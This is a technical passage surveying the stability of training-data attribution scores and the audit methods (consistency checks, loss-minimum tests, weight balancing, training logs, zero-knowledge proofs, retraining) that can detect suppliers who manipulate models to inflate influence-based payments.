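*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) applies training-data attribution to the synthetic tasks used to pretrain models for tabular data. The stability of the task rankings across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Adding up the scores of tasks generated by the same mechanism raised these figures to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. Payments for groups of examples should therefore be a little less sensitive to chance than payments for single examples.

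The scores also depend on the evaluation set. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored 200 training examples for their effect on a model's refusals. Between two sets of harmful prompts, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.862, and the two top-50 lists shared 40 examples (a Jaccard similarity of 0.667). With a set that also contained harmless prompts, the rank correlation fell to between 0.627 and 0.721.

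Even the order of the training data can change an influence score a lot. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two examples of one class between runs. One of these examples received a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when the network saw it later. Across several seeds, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all selected inconsistent sets of examples.

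They propose measuring influence relative to this noise. If a model is trained many times with an example and many times without it, the example's influence on a test input is how easily the two groups of runs can be told apart by their loss on that input. If the losses in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the influence is the difference between the two means, measured in standard deviations.

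Their estimator approximates that distance from a single training run, using gradient dot products collected during training. They compared it with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, in three fine-tuning runs of Llama-3.1-8B. The standard deviation of an example's score across runs, divided by the absolute value of its mean, was on average 64% lower with the new estimator. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the ratio becomes very large for examples whose mean score is near zero.

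Averaging over seeds reduces the noise but takes a lot of training. *LoRIF* (2026) uses 50 seeds to compare estimators with leave-one-out retraining on GPT2-small. Each seed requires one model trained on all the data and 50 models that each omit one example, or 2,550 runs in total. If the seeds are independent, averaging over them cuts the random error to about a seventh of that from a single seed.

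The settings used to compute the scores can matter as much as seeds. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* evaluates scores by the rank correlation between predicted and actual retraining results, as Park and colleagues did for TRAK. Raising the damping of one version of influence functions from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled that correlation. Rescaling every score equally would not have changed it, so the relative scores must have shifted substantially. The best checkpoint also varied, with epoch 5 best for a small network on handwritten digits but poor for a ResNet-9 on photographs. In the toy model of Lee and colleagues, influence peaked sharply when the model moved from one stage of learning to the next, so two checkpoints near such a transition could give quite different rankings.

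Deep networks trained without manipulation can also be far apart in parameter space. Schioppa and colleagues found that when two training runs differ only in a small change to the weight given to some of the data, their parameters diverge, and the distance grows faster than linearly with the number of training steps. So a distance that would look suspicious in a linear model may be ordinary in a deep one.

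#### What chance could explain

To estimate how large a change in rank could pass as ordinary variation, suppose two unmanipulated runs score 50,000 training examples. If the scores are normally distributed and have a rank correlation of 0.85 between runs, an example's rank in the first run determines its chance of reaching the top ten in the second.

| Rank in the first run | Chance of reaching the top ten in the second |
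|---|---|
| 11th | 16% |
| 100th | 2% |
| 1,000th | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 30,000th | Less than 1 in a trillion |

Real scores often include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so these figures give only a rough scale. A move from 11th place to 10th could easily happen by chance, and nobody could identify it as manipulation from the ranking alone. Someone who trains several models normally and submits the most favourable one improves the odds further without altering any weights afterwards.

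The targeted method can move an image from 30,000th place to first, which is far outside this range. Even smaller moves might stand out in a linear classifier. Its training loss is convex, so with a penalty on the weights it has a single minimum. If the data, test set and settings are the same, fully trained runs without manipulation should therefore give nearly the same ranking whatever the seed, and the variation reported for deep networks wouldn't explain a large shift in scores.

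## What can an auditor check?

For a linear classifier with a penalty on its weights, an auditor who has the training data and settings can expose any manipulation by retraining the model, because honest training has only one possible result. Deep networks have no equally simple test. Checks that need little computation each catch some manipulations and miss others, and checking the whole training run takes either a lot of computation or the trainer's cooperation from the first step.

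### Do the reported scores fit together?

An auditor who has the model and can submit test inputs can detect made-up scores without the training data. For a given model and training example, the influence score is the dot product of the test gradient and a fixed vector, $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$. The auditor doesn't know this vector but can work it out from the reported scores.

Suppose the model has two parameters, and test inputs with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ get scores of 3 and $-1$ for some training example. The list must be $(3,-1)$, so a test input with gradient $(2,1)$ must score $2\times3-1=5$. Any other answer is false. Yadav and colleagues do this for all the training examples at once:

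1. Choose $d$ test inputs with linearly independent gradients, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$.
2. Submit the inputs and collect the reported scores in a matrix $I$, with one column per training example.
3. Compute $C=G^{-1}I$, which contains the hidden list for every training example.
4. Submit $d$ new test inputs and check that each one's scores equal its gradient times $C$.

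They prove that an honest calculator passes, but they report no experiment. Taken literally, step 1 is impossible for their image classifiers. The probabilities and the label both add up to 1, so the entries of each gradient sum to zero across the classes. As a result, the CIFAR-10 model has 20,480 weights but at most 18,432 independent gradients. A pseudo-inverse gets around this, but the auditor still needs 18,432 queries before checking can begin. The procedure is impractical for a network with millions of weights.

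A partial check needs only one query per label. Submit the same image once with each possible label, and weight each score by the model's probability for that label. The weighted scores must add up to zero for every training example, because the loss gradients do:

$$\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_\theta(-\log p_k)=-\nabla_\theta\sum_k p_k=0$$

An auditor can check whether the scores for an input's possible labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, sum to zero. For example, if two labels have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a score of 1 for the first requires a score of $-4$ for the second. This check also works for deep networks. The auditor has to allow some error because fast implementations estimate the Hessian from random samples of the training data.

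A bigger weakness of both checks is that they establish only that the scores come from some fixed list, not that the list is the right one. Someone calculating the scores could swap the names of two training examples, so that the target gets the top example's scores on every test input, and still pass both checks. Yadav and colleagues leave cleverer attacks on the calculation to future work, but this swap is simple. An auditor needs the training data to expose it, and with that data can recompute the scores. So false scores aren't always easier to catch than an altered model.

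Recomputing the scores still doesn't expose an altered model.

### Are the probabilities plausible?

Scaling a linear model's weights changes its confidence but not its predicted labels. An auditor can check for this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on a few hundred labelled examples, without access to the weights. If a classifier is right 90% of the time but its average confidence is only 57%, something has probably shrunk its weights.

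A smaller change is harder to detect. In the earlier case with two training examples, cutting the weight by 31% was enough to swap their order. That cut lowers the average probability of the correct label from 0.84 to 0.78. With 200 test examples and 90% accuracy, this drop is about three standard errors.

Comparing the model with one the auditor has trained on similar data is more precise, because the auditor can test both on the same examples. If the auditor plots the audited model's log-odds against the other model's, the points should fall near a line with a slope of 1. A slope of 0.1 suggests that somebody has divided the audited model's weights by ten.

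Temperature scaling could innocently explain the result, so it justifies further questions but doesn't prove cheating. The check is also likely to miss the targeted method when the weights move only a little. The method changes the weights in many directions at once, and the effect on the probabilities may be no larger than the difference between two unmanipulated models trained on different samples. Rescaling a network doesn't change the probabilities at all, so this check can't detect it.

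### Is the model at a minimum of its training loss?

Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether the model is at least at a local minimum, since influence functions assume that it is. They haven't tested this check. The auditor needs the weights, the training data and the exact training loss, including any penalty. One pass over the data then gives the average gradient, which should be zero.

Uniform scaling clearly fails a check that the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. In the case with two training examples, the gradient is 0 at the original weight of 1 and $-0.86$ at the manipulated weight of 0.1. A targeted manipulation of a linear model generally fails too, but its gradient may be very close to zero. A displacement $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, so moving the weights by 0.5 in a direction with curvature 0.001 produces a gradient of only 0.0005. Influence functions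 are most sensitive in such flat directions, so a manipulator has a reason to move the weights along them.

A penalty on the weights makes the check much stronger. If the loss of a linear classifier includes $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the distance between the supplied model and the honest one is at most the length of the gradient at the supplied model divided by $\mu$. With $\mu=0.01$ and a gradient of length 0.0001, that distance is at most 0.01. The smallest manipulation radius that Yadav and colleagues tried was five times as large.

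Without a penalty on large weights, an honestly trained model may fail the check. The Pet and Caltech-101 classifiers have 20 to 30 weights per training image and can probably separate the classes perfectly. Larger weights would then always lower the loss, so the loss would have no minimum and honest training would stop at an arbitrary point.

#### Rescaling and weight decay

If a network is at a minimum of its unpenalized training loss, it is still at one after rescaling. The new gradient is $D^{-1}$ times the old one, which is zero. More generally, if an honest network reaches the lowest possible training loss, so does every network that gives the same probabilities on the training inputs. Checking whether a network is at a minimum therefore can't distinguish between them.

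Weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, changes this. Take a ReLU unit with one incoming weight $a$ and one outgoing weight $b$. Rescaling by $c$ doesn't affect the ordinary loss, but the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(c^2a^2+\frac{b^2}{c^2}\right)$$

At a minimum of the training objective, no other $c$ gives a lower penalty than $c=1$, so $a$ and $b$ must have equal magnitude. If both are 1, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ raises the penalty from $\mu$ to $2.125\mu$ and changes the gradient from zero to $(1.5\mu,-1.5\mu)$.

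With a typical $\mu$ of 0.0001, those entries are 0.00015, which would be easy to miss in a real network's gradient. Comparing the sizes of the paired weights directly is more sensitive, but it is still only a guide. AdamW, a common optimiser, applies the decay separately from the gradient, and the weights needn't settle exactly where the penalised loss is lowest.

#### How large a gradient is normal?

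Most networks never reach a minimum. Training stops after a set number of steps, often deliberately early, and the negative curvature that Schioppa and colleagues measured in ResNets is incompatible with a local minimum. So the auditor would have to train several honest networks to learn how large the final gradient usually is. Rescaling changes the gradient's length, so the auditor would also have to put all the networks in a common form before comparing them. It is unknown whether manipulated networks would fall outside the usual range.

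The auditor could instead continue ordinary training and then recompute the scores. This returns a linear model with a penalty to its unmanipulated state. A network might lose part of the manipulation, as in Han and Tsvetkov's experiment. But an unmanipulated network's rankings also change during training, so some change is weak evidence of manipulation.

### Balancing paired weights before scoring

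An auditor can remove the effect of rescaling without knowing whether it happened. Kim takes each pair of weight blocks $A$ and $B$, multiplies $B$ by $c$ and divides $A$ by $c$, where

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\|A\|}{\|B\|}}$$

An auditor can rescale the weight blocks $A$ and $B$ to the same size, $\sqrt{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$. If the supplier multiplied $B$ by a positive constant $d$ and divided $A$ by $d$, the auditor still gets the same weights, whatever the value of $d$. The rescaling requires the weights and the architecture but no data.

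Besides the tests in which balancing restored the same choice of heads, Kim removed heads from a RoBERTa model over several rounds, computing new gradients each round. The original and rescaled versions ended up 13.48 percentage points apart in accuracy without balancing, but lost the same heads in every round with it. None of these tests involved ranking training examples, but the argument applies directly to influence scores, because identical weights give identical scores.

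Balancing makes the scores consistent but not necessarily right. Kim notes that the heads selected after balancing can still be a bad choice.

The constants are also a clue to whether somebody has rescaled the model. The public models that Kim examined needed constants close to 1, so a constant of 2 would be unusual, though preparing a model for quantisation can also produce one.

Some manipulations survive balancing. A supplier could add two units to the two-unit network, both with an incoming weight of 1 from $x_1$, and with outgoing weights of 1 and $-1$. Their outputs always cancel and each unit is already balanced, yet they raise A's score under the single-checkpoint dot product from 2 to 6, past B's 4. (They do violate the minimum condition under weight decay, because shrinking both lowers the penalty without changing the output.)

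Mixing the components of a LoRA adapter also escapes detection. Kim gives a measure of gradient length that doesn't depend on how the adapter divides its product into two matrices. The corresponding dot product between two examples' gradients would be an influence score that doesn't depend on this division either, but it hasn't been tested.

An auditor can also test the estimator rather than the supplier by randomly rescaling the supplied model and recomputing the ranking, as Kim did for attention heads. If the ranking changes, it depends on an arbitrary choice of weights and is a poor basis for payment, even if nobody cheated.

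### Checking the training run

An auditor who has the data, code, starting weights, data order and random seeds can repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with the model's. This catches any change to the weights, including rescaling. But it takes as much computation as the original training, and rounding differences between machines can prevent an exact match.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces a full repetition of training with a signed log and spot checks. Each log entry contains short fingerprints of the weights before and after one training step, and of the data used. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, and the released model must match the log. The system also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they followed the declared update rule. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion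 parameters. In a reference run with about 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

Spot checks are weak against a manipulation confined to one step. If the system reruns each training step with a probability of 1%, it has a 63% chance of catching a manipulation spread over 100 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching a supplier who rescales the network in a single logged step. Always rerunning the last few steps would help, since later training can't undo a change made there.

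Liu and Sharma want to certify which data went into a model while keeping the training method private. But a supplier could declare a training rule that already includes the attack loss and follow it faithfully, so an auditor of influence scores also has to see the rule.

#### Proofs without disclosure

A supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof to show an auditor that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Yadav and colleagues propose using one to prove that a model was trained honestly, and cite zkDL (2023) and Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024). The supplier first commits to the data and weights by publishing a code that fixes them without disclosing them.

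The main obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a fairly small image network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days. For the line of work that began with zkDL, Liu and Sharma cite less than a second per update at 10 million parameters, or under three hours for 10,000 updates. The networks and proof systems differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both are for models far smaller than current language models.

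Garg and colleagues introduced the first practical proof-of-training system in 2023, and it handled logistic regression. Yadav and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on the same kind of model, so proof of training may be most practical for the models with the strongest evidence of manipulation.

Liang and colleagues' own system is much faster, but it proves a language model's loss and doesn't cover the training steps. The supplier commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the supplier proves the model's loss on that text. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. A rescaled network would pass because its loss is the same, and a targeted manipulation that barely changes the loss could pass too.

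The order of events in this protocol is useful by itself. If the auditor chooses the test set for influence scores after the supplier has fixed the model, the supplier can't optimise against that set. Yadav and colleagues' transfer experiment suggests that this would weaken the targeted method considerably when few places earn a payment (small $k$), but less when many do.

Another system, ZkAudit, covers more of the process. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the supplier proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data, and auditors can later request any function of the weights and data. They could request the influence scores, which would also rule out swapped names.

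A supplier can train several models honestly and pick the one with the most favourable influence scores. Even a perfect proof of training doesn't prevent this unless the auditor sets the seed and the number of steps in advance. The proof must also cover the starting weights, because the supplier may have rescaled them before training.

### Removing examples and retraining

If an example matters, training without it should change the result. To test a ranking, the auditor removes the top-ranked examples, retrains from independent starting weights, and compares the test loss with the loss after removing the same number of examples at random. Li and colleagues ran this test on a ranking that had not been manipulated, using a small network and handwritten digits. The test loss rose 2.1 times as fast when they removed top-ranked examples as when they removed random ones.

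The group test, which removes the top-ranked training examples together, could detect that most of a ranking had been reordered, but it could miss a single example falsely placed near the top. If nine of the top ten examples belong there, removing all ten still has most of the expected effect.

An auditor can easily test one example in a linear classifier, because retraining is quick and has almost no random variation. In a deep network, the effect of removing one example may be far smaller than the variation between random seeds. If the effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, detecting it at three standard errors takes about 1,800 runs with the example and 1,800 without. Removing all of one vendor's data is more practical, and the result is closer to the information a payment scheme needs.

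A ranking that fails this test isn't necessarily manipulated, because unmanipulated influence scores can also predict the effects of retraining poorly. The auditor should therefore run the same test on a ranking from an independently trained model.

### Why certified intervals don't help here

Li and colleagues' certified intervals cover every data distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, meaning that one could turn the real data into it by moving the examples an average distance of at most $\epsilon$. For a convex model, the interval is approximately

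$$\mathcal I\pm\epsilon L_S$$

where $L_S$ limits how fast the score's sensitivity to a data point changes as that point moves. Removing one of $n$ examples changes the distribution by at most the diameter of the data divided by $n$, so a fairly small $\epsilon$ covers every such removal.

This calculation pairs each alternative dataset with the model that minimises the loss on it. A supplier who manipulates the model instead keeps the data and chooses parameters that don't minimise the loss. The derivation assumes that the average gradient is zero, which is false for such a model. The deep-network version holds the trained parameters fixed and varies only the data, so it doesn't cover a change to the model either.

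An auditor can use self-influence, an example's influence on itself, to check the training data for wrong labels. In the same work, Li and colleagues changed 10% of CIFAR-10's training labels and ranked the images by self-influence. The top 20% contained 94.1% of the changed labels.

### Checks and manipulations

In this table, "argued" means that the result follows from a derivation or a protocol's design, without an experiment on manipulated influence scores.

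| Check | False scores | Uniform scaling | Targeted optimisation | Rescaling a network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of scores | Catches careless ones, misses swapped names | Misses | Misses | Misses | Argued |
| Recomputing scores from the data and model | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Argued |
| Comparing probabilities | Misses | Catches large changes | May miss | Misses | Argued |
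| Minimum of the training loss | Misses | Catches | Catches in linear models with a penalty, unclear in networks | Catches only with weight decay, and weakly | Argued |
| Balancing paired weights | Misses | Misses | Misses | Removes the effect | Tested by Kim on attention heads, argued for influence scores |
| Test set chosen after the model | Misses | Misses | Weakens, especially for small $k$ | Unknown | Tested by Yadav and colleagues on linear models |
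| Signed log with spot checks | Misses | Catches if it repeats an altered step | Catches if it repeats an altered step | Catches if it repeats an altered step | Overhead tested by Liu and Sharma, use against score manipulation argued |
| Full repetition or proof of training | Misses unless it includes the scores | Catches | Catches | Catches | Argued, with costs measured on small models |
| Removal and retraining | Catches large errors | Catches large errors | Catches in linear models, may miss one example in a network | Catches large errors | Tested by Li and colleagues on an honest ranking only, otherwise argued |
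| Certified intervals | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Argued |
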